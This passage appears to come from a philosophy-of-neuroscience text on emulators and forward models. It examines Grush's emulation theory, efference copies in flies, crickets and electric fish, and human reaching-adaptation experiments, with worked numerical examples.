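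Grush uses phantom limbs to illustrate how an emulator could learn. Some people who have lost an arm still feel it, and some of them can move the phantom at will. Those who can't were often paralysed in that arm before the amputation. Grush suggests that during the paralysis the emulator learned that commands produced no movement, and that it still predicts none. In people who had no such period, the emulator never received evidence against its old predictions. *A neuropsychological approach to motor control and imagery* (Tomasino and colleagues, 2004) cites a person born without a hand who could still imagine moving both hands. If that person had an emulator for the missing hand, it cannot have learned from that hand's feedback. Grush notes that some cases of paralysis don't fit his explanation, and he leaves open when emulators adapt.

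### Whether imagery and control share an emulator

If one emulator serves both movement and imagery, damage to it should affect both. Gaveau, Desmurget and Baraduc (2004), in *From semantic analogy to theoretical confusion?*, point to patients with parietal cortex damage who move normally but whose imagined movements have abnormal timing. These cases don't refute the theory, because Grush allows that other processes must set up the emulator and take it off-line, and damage to those processes could impair imagery alone.

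Reed, Grubb and Winkielman (2004), in *Emulation theory offers conceptual gains but needs filters*, report that people with Parkinson's disease have difficulty with motor imagery, but people with a wasted cerebellum don't. If so, that is a problem for Grush, who follows Ito and others in placing the body's emulator in the cerebellum. Either the emulator is somewhere else, or only part of it is in the cerebellum, or imagery uses a different emulator. Reed and colleagues suspect that emulation draws on several parts of the brain.

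Donchin and Raz (2004), in *Where in the brain does the forward model lurk?*, argue that an emulator used for control must be fast but can be rough, while one used for imagery should be accurate but needn't run faster than the body. They add that imagery needs a gate that either passes or blocks sensory signals, whereas a Kalman filter weights them by reliability.

Mathematically, a gate is a filter whose gain is always 0 or 1. Murphy works this way, since its grid follows either the camera or its own predictions, never a mix. But the filter's formula for the gain doesn't explain how the gate closes. When somebody sits still and imagines reaching, the sensors are no worse than before. With variances of 4 and 12, the formula still gives a gain of 0.25, so the reading that the arm hasn't moved should keep pulling the estimate back. Grush acknowledges that something else has to override the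 formula, but his theory doesn't specify what. The Kalman filter therefore explains much more about how an emulator contributes to control than about how the brain uses the same emulator in imagery.

### What ties an emulator to its target

Grush says that the number and nature of an emulator's variables, and the laws by which they change, determine which system it emulates. This criterion distinguishes an emulator of the image from an emulator of the arm, but not an emulator of one person's arm from an emulator of another arm of the same build. Similarly, the shape of the groove didn't single out one of several identical courses.

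Stojanov and Bickhard (2004), in *Representation*, ask how an emulation could be true or false. They argue that if an outside observer decides what the emulation is about, we must then explain the observer's own representations. They recommend starting from anticipations, because an anticipation can turn out false and the organism can detect this itself.

The Kalman filter has something of this kind. The reading of 13 came from the particular arm that the controller commands, and the difference of 3 corrected a prediction about that arm. These connections are idle during imagery, but the emulator is still the one they corrected. Bechtel's slides suggest a similar idea, that representations might be presentations that a system has taken off-line, so that their earlier causal links determine what they are about.

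MetaToto, Stein's extension of Toto, shows that earlier contact with the target isn't always necessary. Stein wanted the robot to go to places it had only been told about. She disconnected its sensors and motors from the world and gave it imaginary sonar readings based on a description, and it formed the same sort of memories as it would have by exploring. Although no signal from those places had ever reached it, its memories were about them because of the description, just as the groove was about a particular course because somebody had cut it to fit.

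Both answers rely on history, and Stojanov and Bickhard object to one version of that approach, which bases a part's function on its evolution. They borrow Millikan's example of a lion that forms by chance from molecules in the air and is identical to a lion in a zoo. It has no ancestors, so on this view its organs have no functions, even though they work just as well. They conclude that history can make no causal difference to what an organism does now. That seems right, but history could still matter to what a state is about. A photograph shows one identical twin and not the other because of who stood in front of the camera, even if the print would have looked the same either way.

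### Is decoupling too strong or too weak?

Grush's 1997 test is demanding. *Representation II* observes that the test reclassifies much of what neuroscientists call representations as presentations, including any state that an animal uses only while perceiving its target. Webb considers a similar requirement for internal models and notes that it might seem to exclude animals with small brains, though there is evidence that jumping spiders plan routes.

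Suppose two robots use the same Kalman filter, always with a gain of 0.25, but only one has a switch that disconnects its sensors so that it can plan. It would be odd if the estimate of 10.75 represented the arm's position only in the robot with the switch, when both filters reached it in the same way. Unlike a photocell, both filters have a rule that would carry the estimate forward if the readings stopped. We can test whether a device has such a rule by cutting off its input, even if the device never does this itself.

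Decoupling alone, though, is too weak a criterion. *Representation 1* describes experiments by Patricia Goldman-Rakic in which an animal sees a signal indicating which way to move but has to wait before moving. Some neurons stay active throughout the delay, after the signal has gone, and then stop promptly. Their activity is decoupled from the signal, but they hold one value, as the heater's integrator does. They are a memory, and this result doesn't show that they model anything.

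A free-running oscillator, which does more than hold a value, also passes the decoupling test. A pendulum in a sealed box needs no input from the tides or the traffic, so it is decoupled from both without being a model of either. Clark and Grush avoid this consequence if a state stands in for a target only when it matches the target and the system uses the match, as Gładziejewski's conditions require. But then the match and its use mainly determine whether the state is a model, and decoupling contributes less. The important question about a disconnected emulator is whether it keeps changing as the arm would have.

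### The five questions

1. Correspondence: yes, if the emulator has learned the body's present behaviour. An emulator of the image, such as Murphy's, corresponds to the arm only indirectly.
2. Use: yes. The controller chooses its next command from the emulator's output, and Murphy chooses its whole path that way.
3. Decoupling: yes, for a while. Without readings, the emulator gradually loses track of a real arm, but this does no harm when the arm is only imaginary.
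4. Error: the filter registers every difference between prediction and reading, but not its cause. A difference of 3 centimetres could come from a twitch, a bad reading or an outdated emulator, and only a run of errors in the same direction points to the emulator. Off-line, it registers nothing.
5. Source of the match: learning, in Murphy's case. The grid acquired its rules from the camera and the motor commands, although Mel decided that each unit should stand for a pixel. In an engineer's Kalman filter, the engineer usually supplies the rule.

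## Efference copies in crickets and electric fish

Grush's emulator takes a copy of a motor command and turns it into the sensory signal that the movement should produce. A nervous system can also send such a copy to its sensory areas just to switch something off, without predicting the command's effects. Singing crickets do roughly this. African electric fish use a similar copy to learn the shape of the signal that their own bodies produce.

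### A rotated head and a rotated eye

According to Webb (2004), in *Neural mechanisms for prediction*, Descartes may have been the first to note that the world seems to move when something else moves the eye, but not when we move it ourselves. In 1950, two research groups independently proposed that the brain uses a copy of its own command to tell the difference. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes both groups' experiments.

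In Germany, von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied a blowfly reflex called the optokinetic response. When a fly's surroundings move to the right, the fly turns right to keep its view steady. When the fly turns left of its own accord, its view also sweeps to the right, so the reflex should pull it back, but it doesn't. To test whether the fly switches the reflex off whenever it moves, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal sweep of its view. Once this fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

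Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly subtracts the sweep it expects from the sweep it sees. If the fly had switched the reflex off instead, it would not have kept circling. When a fly turns left at 10 degrees a second, the view normally sweeps right at 10, as the fly expects, and the difference is zero. With its head rotated, the view sweeps left at 10, so the difference is 20 degrees a second to the left. The reflex then turns the fly further left, which increases the difference.

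In the United States, Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish and covered the other with foil, and the fish also circled. It kept circling after he removed the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum, but stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, that received signals from the rotated eye. He inferred that this area combines visual signals with a "corollary discharge" from the motor system.

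These experiments suggest that some information about the command reaches the visual system, but they do not show that the animal has a forward model. Suppose the fly's command is simply "make the view sweep right at 10", and a feedback controller turns the fly until it does. A fly with this controller would also circle if its view were reversed. The controller's goal would also serve as its prediction, as in Webb's extreme case of an emulator that only copies the goal.

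Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called their signal an efference copy. Webb finds both 1950 terms ambiguous because each could refer to a forward model's input, which is a copy of the motor command, or to its output, which the brain can subtract from sensory input. A motor command and a pattern of light on the retina are different kinds of signal, and Webb notes in a set of seminar slides that neither 1950 paper explains how the animal translates one into the other. Researchers on forward models now mostly use "efference copy" for the input.

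Feedback from a movement can also look like the effect of an efference copy. Some visual neurons in crayfish stop responding to moving objects while the eye moves, but this happens even when an experimenter moves the eye and there is no command to copy. Physiologists therefore prefer to block the movement and record the effect of the command alone.

### The singing cricket

A male field cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together, producing more than 100 decibels at the source. His ears are on his front legs. Without protection, his song would dull his hearing, and he would miss other males singing nearby.

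Poulet and Hedwig (2003), in *A corollary discharge mechanism modulates central auditory processing in singing crickets*, recorded from an auditory nerve cell called the omega neuron while crickets sang. Crickets rarely sing during such recordings, so the experimenters injected a drug into the brain to make them sing. Auditory neurons fired in response to the cricket's own song, but less than they did to 100-decibel sounds when the cricket was resting.

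Poulet and Hedwig then removed one forewing, so that the cricket made its singing movements without producing sound. Inhibitory signals still reached the auditory neurons in time with the wings. Finally, they cut the motor and sensory nerves other than the auditory ones, so that the wings could no longer move or send back sensory signals. The inhibition still kept time with the song commands, which the experimenters recorded from the stump of a wing nerve. The inhibition therefore came from a copy of the command.

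*The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006) traced the signal that inhibits a cricket's hearing while it sings to a single identified interneuron, a nerve cell that connects other nerve cells. The researchers recorded from this cell and an auditory neuron at the same time. When they made the interneuron fire, the auditory neuron responded less to sound, and when they silenced the interneuron during singing, the inhibition disappeared. The interneuron plays no part in producing the song. According to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*, the circuit that generates the song's rhythm drives the interneuron, which connects directly to neurons in the auditory pathway.

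Each chirp consists of about four bursts of sound, and the omega neuron responds to each burst 15 to 20 milliseconds later. The inhibition is precisely timed to match these responses. But its strength does not vary with the size of the wing movements, and it continues when a missing wing leaves no sound to cancel. During silent singing, it also weakens the response to external sounds. The interneuron's signal determines when hearing is turned down but does not predict what the cricket will hear.

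A fixed delay, like the building-site timer's four-second setting, records only one fact, even if one could argue that getting the delay right requires a prediction. Webb accepts that even a simple gate may need to anticipate how long the sensory effect will last.

The cricket's wings also stir the air, which could trigger the escape response that normally protects him from predators. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that these wind-sensitive neurons are also inhibited in time with the song, but by a different interneuron. The cricket therefore uses separate inhibitory signals for sound and wind, although a model of the wings could have predicted both.

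### The electric fish's negative image

Mormyrids are African fish that produce brief electric pulses from an organ at the base of the tail. They use the pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects. They also detect the weak electric fields of worms and insects, using a separate set of receptors.

For communication, the fish has a gate much like the cricket's. A copy of the pulse command inhibits the neurons that process communication signals just as the fish's own pulse arrives, which leaves them free to respond to other fish. This would not work for finding prey, because the prey-detecting receptors respond to each of the fish's own pulses for about 100 milliseconds. A gate that shut for that long after each pulse would never open at 10 or more pulses a second. *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell, 2019) reports that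 a resting fish commonly produces 1 to 5 pulses a second, and a foraging fish up to 60.

Bell gave these fish a drug that paralyses the muscles and silences the electric organ. The spinal cord still sends out the command to discharge, and an electrode beside the tail can record it. Bell recorded from neurons in the electrosensory lobe, the brain region that first receives signals from the skin.

At first, the command alone had no effect on the neuron. Bell then delivered an artificial electric pulse with every command, and the neuron responded with a pause followed by a burst of firing. Over several minutes this response almost vanished. When he stopped the artificial pulses, the neuron responded to the command alone with a roughly upside-down version of its original response to the pulse. Physiologists call this a negative image. It gradually faded as the commands continued without pulses.

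The inverted response after the pulse stopped shows that a signal had been cancelling the pulse's effect during the pairing. A neuron that had only become less responsive to the pulse would not have responded this way.

### The learning rule

The lobe resembles the cerebellum. Its Purkinje-like neurons receive signals from the skin and from parallel fibres, thin nerve fibres that carry the efference copy. The copy arrives as a brief burst, but the response it has to cancel lasts 100 milliseconds. *A temporal basis for predicting the sensory consequences of motor commands* (Kennedy, Wayne and colleagues, 2014) found that relay cells spread the burst out, so different fibres fire at different delays after the command.

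Each fibre's connection to the neuron then weakens if the fibre's signal arrives shortly before the neuron fires a particular kind of spike, and strengthens if the signal arrives after the spike. The rule is called anti-Hebbian because it reverses the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that an input that helps a neuron fire grows stronger.

A simplified version shows why this produces a negative image. Write s for the effect of the fish's pulse on the neuron's firing at one particular delay, and w for the effect of the fibres active at that delay. The neuron's response is

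r = s + w

and after every command the connection changes by

Δw = −ηr

where η sets the speed of learning. The connection stops changing only when r is zero, which means that w = −s. Suppose η is 0.5 and the pulse changes the number of spikes by +8, −4 and +2 at three successive delays.

| Command | Early response | Middle response | Late response |
|---|---|---|---|
| first with pulse | +8 | −4 | +2 |
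| second with pulse | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| third with pulse | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| after many pulses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first without pulse | −8 | +4 | −2 |
| second without pulse | −4 | +2 | −1 |

Real neurons take minutes, rather than a few pulses, to learn to cancel the fish's own signal. A worm's electric field doesn't occur at a fixed delay after the fish's command, so it strengthens each connection about as often as it weakens it. The fish can therefore cancel its own signal and still detect the worm.

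This equation has the same form as the integral controller's, so the negative image amounts to a row of integrators, one for each delay.

*Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli* (Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell, 2018) showed that negative images improved the detection of prey-like signals, both in the neurons and in the fish's behaviour. Disrupting the changes in the connections made both worse.

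### When the fish moves

Bell's fish could not move, but a swimming fish bends its tail, which moves the electric organ relative to the skin. Wallach and Sawtell (2022), in *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, implanted electrodes in the lobe and recorded for 30 to 134 hours while fish swam in a round tank. They could compare the lobe's output with its input from one patch of skin.

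Bending the tail towards that patch strengthened the input in some parts of the tank and weakened it in others, because the wall distorts the electric field. A copy of the tail command alone therefore cannot predict how the input will change. In a computer simulation, a lobe that received only the tail's position cancelled the effects of tail bending poorly. When it also received the position of the wall, or signals from the rest of the skin, it cancelled those effects almost completely.

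The real fish did nearly as well. Wallach and Sawtell identified 26 cells as probable output cells. These cells responded to objects near their patch of skin but hardly at all to the tail, wherever the fish was.

To test whether the lobe learns predictions for particular situations, they paralysed other fish and paired the command with two opposite pulses. An extra electrical cue elsewhere on the body accompanied the positive pulse but not the negative one. After more than an hour and a half, they left out the pulses. The cells gave the negative image of the response to the positive pulse when the cue was present, and switched immediately to the negative image of the response to the negative pulse when it was absent.

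The problem in this experiment is easier than the one in the tank, because simple addition would solve it. The command alone can supply +5 to cancel a negative pulse with an effect of −5. When the pulse is positive, with an effect of +5, the cue need only add −10 to bring the total to −5. In the tank, the same bend of the tail must raise the prediction in one place and lower it in another. Adding a tail signal to a place signal cannot do this, so some cells have to respond to particular combinations of signals. The simulation had 1,000 such cells, each receiving one to three randomly chosen inputs. Wallach and Sawtell leave open how signals about the surroundings reach the real lobe in time to be useful.

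The predictions also carry over to different discharge rates. Dempsey and colleagues found that negative images learned at low rates still cancelled the fish's signals accurately after an abrupt change to high rates, though they tested only this kind of change.

Some matches between the fish's brain and body, however, don't depend on learning. Testosterone lengthens the electric pulse, so the gate in the communication pathway has to shut at a different time. *Hormonal coordination of motor output and internal prediction* (2023) reports that the hormone shifted the gate's timing similarly in fish whose electric organs had been surgically silenced, which left them no feedback from which to learn the change.

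WashU's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* (2026) describes a later study by Jarzyna and Carlson, who recorded from every step of the pathway within individual fish. Timing shifts due to hormones, growth and species differences all first appeared in the same small group of neurons. According to Fukutomi and Carlson's description of the anatomy, these neurons feed the communication gate, but the efference copy for the negative image takes another route. The gate's timing can therefore change with the body without any error detection.

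### Insects and Webb's criteria

Webb proposes three tests for whether an insect's motor signals act as a forward model. The motor signals should affect the particular sensory signals that matter to the behaviour, match the expected feedback in size and timing, and adapt when the link between movement and sensation changes. She allows the model to be approximate, or even a lookup table, and does not require the animal to run it off-line.

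The cricket's interneuron passes the tests of targeting and timing but not size, and Poulet and Hedwig's results do not show that it adapts. The fish's negative image passes all three tests. Other insect behaviour looks more promising than the song circuit. Crickets that lose one of the two wind-sensing organs at the rear of the abdomen can recover their escape direction, but only if they have moved freely and felt the wind they create. Flies in a flight simulator seem to ignore visual motion in the direction that their own turn should produce but respond to motion in the opposite direction. Webb cautions that a fly may be adapting to the simulator during the experiment.

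Dragonflies are a more difficult case. Mischiati, Lin, Leonardo and colleagues tracked the head and body of dragonflies as they caught prey in flight. The head turned predictively to keep the prey in view, and the body then turned to line up with the prey's flight path. They concluded that dragonflies use forward and inverse models of their own bodies and models of how prey moves, and that they use vision mainly to respond to the prey's unexpected movements. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which runs their laboratory, compared these models with the ones that guide human behaviour.

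Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, describe the steering more simply. The dragonfly keeps the prey directly overhead, its body aligned with the prey's direction of flight, and its eyes on the prey. Each of these could in principle be the setpoint of a feedback controller. Lin and Leonardo still say that internal models guide the flight, so they do not offer the rules as a rival explanation.

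Feedback alone would make the head lag, because the view would have to shift before the head could respond. The predictive head movements are therefore good evidence for some internal signal about the body's coming turn, but weaker evidence for a detailed model. If the body always responds to a steering command in the same way, the dragonfly could send the head a copy of the command with the direction reversed and a suitable delay. Adding a small weight to one side of the body might distinguish the two possibilities, because a fixed copy would keep turning the head by the old amount, while an adaptable forward model would adjust to the body's new response.

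### A model of the body or a stored association

The electric fish's negative image is easier to assess because physiologists know how the fish acquires it. It can reasonably be called a stored association. *Packet information encoding in a cerebellum-like circuit* describes the connections as storing a mirror image of recently received signals. In Bell's experiment, the fish learned to cancel a pulse from laboratory equipment while its own electric organ was silent. The lobe evidently learns whatever signal follows the command, even one the fish's body didn't produce.

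But a stored association can also be a model. The negative image has to match the size and order of a whole series of effects, whereas a single integrator holds only one number. Swapping the connections for the early and late delays would make the cancellation fail. The image is like the groove in the toy car in this way, except that it is learned from experience. It also meets the neuroscientists' definition of a forward model, because it predicts the sensory signal from a command and, in swimming fish, from signals about the current situation.

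It is much less clear that the fish models its body. None of these experiments found separate components that represent the electric organ, the tail and the water and interact as those things do. The simulated lobe worked without them, using random combinations of inputs and adjustable connections. On present evidence, the negative image is closer to a lookup table than to Grush's articulated emulator.

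Changing the water's conductivity could provide a further test, since this would alter the fish's electric field at every tail position. A lookup table would have to relearn its prediction for each position separately, as in the example of the arm that picks up a hammer.

### The five questions

| Question | Singing cricket | Electric fish |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | In timing only. The strength of the inhibition does not follow the size of the wing movements. | Yes, in timing, size and direction, once the fish has learned the image. |
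| Use | Yes. Silencing the interneuron removes the inhibition of hearing. | Yes. Disrupting the learning makes the fish worse at detecting prey-like signals. |
| Decoupling | The inhibition continues without any song, but only while the song commands continue. | The image appears without the pulse, but it needs the command and fades if the pulse stays absent. |
| Error | There is no evidence that the circuit registers errors. The inhibition continues when the wings are silent. | Any response left over after cancellation changes the connections, whatever caused it. |
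| Source of the match | The wiring supplies the delay, and nothing shows that the cricket learns it. | Learning produces the image, using whichever signals regularly follow the command. |

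## Human reaching: forward model or adjusted controller

Physiologists can record an electric fish's learned prediction from single nerve cells. In healthy people they mostly have to infer predictions from behaviour, usually from how people adapt. Someone wearing glasses that shift the view sideways misses a cup at first but soon reaches accurately again. The standard explanation is that the brain has corrected a forward model of the arm, but a controller with no forward model would also improve if it changed its commands after each miss.

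### Why adaptation does not settle the question

Suppose someone reaches for a target with their hand hidden, while a cursor on a screen shows its position. The experimenter then rotates the cursor's path 30 degrees clockwise. The directions of the hand, cursor and target are h, y and t, measured in degrees clockwise from straight ahead.

If the brain uses a forward model, it predicts that the cursor will go to h + b, where b is a learned correction that starts at zero. It chooses h so that the prediction equals the target, which means that h = t − b. After the reach, it changes b by a fraction η of the difference between the cursor and the prediction:

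b → b + η(y − t)

The alternative is that the brain has only a policy, a rule that gives a command for each target, and changes the command directly after a miss:

h → h − η(y − t)

These two hypotheses predict the same reaches. Raising b by η(y − t) lowers h by the same amount, because h = t − b. If η is 0.2 and the target is straight ahead, both hypotheses predict that the error falls from 30 degrees to 24 and then to 19.2. Both also predict an after-effect, in which the hand keeps veering left for a while after the experimenter removes the rotation.

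So a person can adapt well without a forward model. To find out whether someone has one, an experimenter needs either a task in which the two hypotheses lead to different reaches or evidence of prediction from something other than adaptation.

### Pushing against a robot

In Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi's classic 1994 experiment on adaptation, people reached for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm. The robot pushed their hands off course with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. Their hand paths curved at first and straightened with practice. When the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing, the paths curved the other way.

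The after-effect shows that people had learned to produce forces that opposed the robot's. If they had merely stiffened their arms, their reaches would have gone straight once the force stopped. Researchers often describe this as learning an internal model of the force field, which is fair if "internal model" includes any learned rule for producing suitable commands. But the experiment shows only that people adapted, not that the brain predicted anything.

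Mathis and colleagues studied the same kind of learning in mice. When they used light to silence the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position, while a force field pushed the forelimb, the mice could no longer update their later commands. In mice that had already partly adapted, silencing this area stopped further learning but left the learned commands intact. An adjusted policy could explain this separation between learning a correction and carrying it out, and so could a forward model stored elsewhere in the brain.

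### Judging hand position in the dark

A more direct way to look for prediction is to ask people where their hand is. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested eight men in 300 trials each. In each trial, a man saw his arm for two seconds, then moved his hand slowly left or right in the dark, up to 30 centimetres, until he heard a tone. Motors pushed the hand along with a force of 3 newtons, resisted it with the same force, or left it alone. After the tone, he used a trackball in his other hand to mark where he thought his thumb was.

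The men overestimated how far they had moved. The average overestimate grew to 0.9 centimetres over the first second, then gradually shrank. The variance of their estimates also grew for about a second, then levelled off at about 2 square centimetres. The assisting force increased the overestimate and the resisting force reduced it, but neither affected the variance.

A Kalman filter, the method Grush uses to combine predictions with measurements, reproduced this pattern. At first, the filter relies on its forward model because the man has just seen his arm. The model slightly overestimates the effect of force on the arm, and the error builds up. As the estimate becomes less certain, the filter gives more weight to signals from the muscles and joints, which reduce the error. Simpler models that used only the commands or only the senses did not fit the results. With commands alone, the overestimate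 would keep growing.

Wolpert and colleagues set the forward model to exaggerate the effect of force because they already knew that people overestimate the distance. The theory therefore doesn't explain why people overshoot rather than undershoot. It does explain the rise and fall of the error and the different effects of the two forces, which is good evidence for prediction. But the men reported their estimates only after they had stopped moving, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain uses such estimates to choose commands.

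### Touching one's own hand

People find it hard to tickle themselves. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert used two robots to test whether this depends on an exact prediction of the touch. Participants moved one robot with the left hand, and the other copied the movement by stroking the right palm with foam. The experimenters could delay the stroke by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotate its direction by up to 90 degrees.

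The touch felt more ticklish as the delay increased from zero to 200 milliseconds, and as the stroke's direction moved further from the hand's. The participants produced the touch themselves even when the experimenters delayed or turned the stroke, so knowing this can't explain why some strokes felt more ticklish than others. The singing cricket turns its hearing down at the right times, whatever sound its wings make, but these participants' brains seem to have compared the touch with a prediction of its timing and direction.

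This experiment shows that the brain makes a prediction that affects perception. However, the brain could use that prediction to reduce a sensation without using it to guide a reach.

### Disturbing the cerebellum

*Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (Miall, Christensen and colleagues, 2007) tested whether prediction guides reaching by using magnetic pulses to disturb the cerebellum, which many researchers think contains the forward model. Each participant moved their right index finger steadily to the right without being able to see it. After 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, a sound was the signal to reach quickly up and to the left, towards a target seen earlier. On half the trials, a coil delivered three pulses over the right side of the cerebellum during the tenth of a second before the reach usually began.

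Signals from the arm reach the brain late, so a brain that relied on them alone would place a moving finger behind its true position. If the finger moves right at 20 centimetres a second and the signals are 138 milliseconds old, the brain places it 2.8 centimetres too far to the left. For a target 30 centimetres directly above the finger's true position, a reach planned from the wrong position will be about 5 degrees clockwise of the right direction.

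The 32 participants started their reaches 5.1 degrees further clockwise with the pulses than without them. Miall and colleagues calculated that the errors matched an estimate of hand position that was 138 milliseconds out of date. They concluded that the cerebellum normally brings the estimate up to date, and that the pulses had prevented this.

Magnetic pulses are loud and can startle people and make their neck muscles twitch, so the controls matter. Pulses over the cerebellum increased the final error by 1.7 centimetres, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 centimetres for startling clicks or pulses over the neck, the motor cortex or the parietal cortex. When nine people held the arm still before reaching, pulses over the cerebellum had little effect, as expected if an old estimate of a still hand is as good as a new one. When 13 people moved to the left instead, their reaches started 2.8 degrees anticlockwise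 of normal. This reversal is the strongest evidence, because a general disturbance of aiming would not depend on which way the hand had been moving.

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that the brain uses a prediction to control a reach, but it doesn't show that the prediction comes from a copy of the command. The finger was moving steadily, so the brain could have estimated its position by extrapolating from recently felt movement. Having people suddenly change speed just before the sound might distinguish these possibilities, because the command would change before the felt movement did.

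### Reaching in a mirror

Shadmehr and Krakauer (2008) proposed that the cerebellum builds models that predict the sensory results of commands, and that the parietal cortex combines these predictions with feedback. Krakauer later co-wrote the main challenge to the idea that people adapt their reaches by correcting such a model. In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) accept that the brain has forward models, that these adapt, and that they help track the body. But they argue that unintentional adaptation to an error adjusts the policy directly.

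The test reversed vision left to right, so that the cursor goes left when the hand goes right (y = −h). Suppose the target is 10 degrees to the right, so the correct response is to move the hand 10 degrees left. The hand starts by going 10 degrees right, so the cursor goes 10 degrees left and misses by 20. With η at 0.2, the policy rule sends the hand 14 degrees right on the next reach, and the miss grows to 24 degrees. On the third reach, the hand goes 18.8 degrees right and the miss grows to 28.8.

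A forward model with only the single correction b would make exactly the same mistakes, but one that learned the result of each command separately could solve the problem. Suppose the person tries to reach another target, 10 degrees to the left, by moving the hand left, and the cursor goes right. The forward model has now learned that moving the hand left takes the cursor right, which is the fact needed to reach the right-hand target. The policy rule can't use the miss this way, because a miss only changes the command for the target the person was trying to reach, and perhaps for nearby targets.

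In three experiments with 47 participants in total, Hadjiosif and colleagues measured implicit adaptation, the part of learning that happens without a deliberate strategy. Under mirror reversal, this adaptation made errors larger. Its time course and its variation between targets fitted direct adjustment of the policy and did not fit learning through a forward model.

How strongly this counts against forward models depends on how flexible the forward model is assumed to be. Hadjiosif's *Tools* page has a simulation of both kinds of learning where users can change how widely learning about one movement spreads to others. If it spreads equally to every movement, the forward model has in effect only one correction, and it behaves like the policy rule. The experiments are therefore evidence against a forward model that can learn the reversal and guides implicit adaptation. A forward model that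 can only shift all its predictions together might be consistent with them, but it would contain very little information about how the hand and the cursor are related.

Wolpert, Miall and Kawato pointed out that the brain receives a sensory error, such as a cursor to the left of the target, rather than the error in its motor command. It has to convert the sensory error into a change of command. The minus sign in the policy rule makes this conversion by assuming that moving the hand left also moves the cursor left, which is normally true but false in a mirror.

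The brain could get a converted error from the corrections people make during a reach. *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* notes that people correct their course even on the first trial after a disturbance, and models how a network could learn from such feedback. If the brain added part of each correction to its next command, it would gradually need fewer corrections. But when people see their reach in a mirror, their corrections also start out in the wrong direction, so learning from them would make their reaches worse.

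The policy rule therefore does depend on how the hand and the view are related, but only through a single fact, like the four seconds stored in the gate's timer. Nothing in the rule reproduces the movement of the arm.

### Later experiments

One reply to Hadjiosif and colleagues is that people in a mirror task also use deliberate strategies, which might distort the implicit part of their learning. Wang and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, removed the need for strategies. The cursor went to the mirror image of the target whatever direction the hand took. Participants knew this and tried to ignore the cursor. Over three days and 3,636 reaches, the hands of 13 people still drifted in the direction that would have increased the error in a real mirror task, and the drift weakened only moderately.

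This makes it unlikely that strategies caused the wrong direction. But it doesn't help decide between the two hypotheses. No command could have brought the cursor to the target, so even a perfect forward model would have had nothing useful to learn.

Wang and Taylor's second experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple policy rule. They compared 12 people who had mirror-reversed feedback with 12 who had feedback rotated by 90 degrees. Adaptation to the rotation was more consistent with a correction to the reach's direction, whereas adaptation to the mirror was more consistent with a correction to its left-right and front-back position. The implicit process therefore seems to be sensitive to the kind of distortion, yet it still corrects for the mirror in the wrong direction, for reasons Wang and Taylor leave open.

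People can learn to move with mirror-reversed vision, but apparently not by this process. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, participants learned to follow a moving target with a rotated or mirror-reversed cursor. When the cursor returned to normal, the rotation group's movements were still off by about 25 degrees, while the mirror group showed no after-effect. The researchers concluded that the mirror group had built a new controller instead of adapting the old one. Reviewers warned that a difference in after-effects does not by itself show that the controller has changed.

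*Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach* (Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson, 2026) used a much smaller reversal. Its 42 participants reached for targets 10 degrees to either side of the midline, half with a 20-degree rotation and half with a mirror that produced errors of similar size. Implicit processes did not help the mirror group learn. This counts against the view that an unconscious forward model would master a small reversal quickly. It is weaker evidence for the policy rule, which predicts that implicit adaptation will make errors worse, not just fail to help.

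A policy rule could also explain another experiment that seems to favour prediction. In this experiment, people prepared to reach for a target but sometimes held back, while an animation showed the cursor missing. Their later reaches shifted in the direction opposite to the apparent miss. *Motor learning without movement* (2021) attributes this shift to sensory prediction errors, the differences between what the brain expected to sense and what it sensed. That explanation would require the brain to predict the result of a movement that never happened. A policy rule would need only the intended target and the visible miss, and people had both.

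Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, fixed the handle in place, so people moved the cursor by pushing the handle without moving their hand. They still adapted when the cursor moved at an angle to the push. Szarka and colleagues suggest that the brain predicts a movement from its own command. Their result fits poorly with the rival account in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, which says that people adapt until the hand feels as if it is at the target. It fits better with the policy rule, which doesn't depend on where the hand feels as if it is.

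Implicit learning can continue even when it makes people miss the target, for instance when they have deliberately aimed to one side to compensate for a rotation. The error that drives it therefore can't be the distance between the cursor and the target. It looks more like the distance between the cursor and where the person aimed. Defenders of forward models can call that place a prediction, but a controller that simply compares the cursor with its own aim would learn in the same way, so the finding doesn't rule out the policy rule. The goal can take the place of a prediction here, as it can for von Holst and Mittelstaedt's circling fly.

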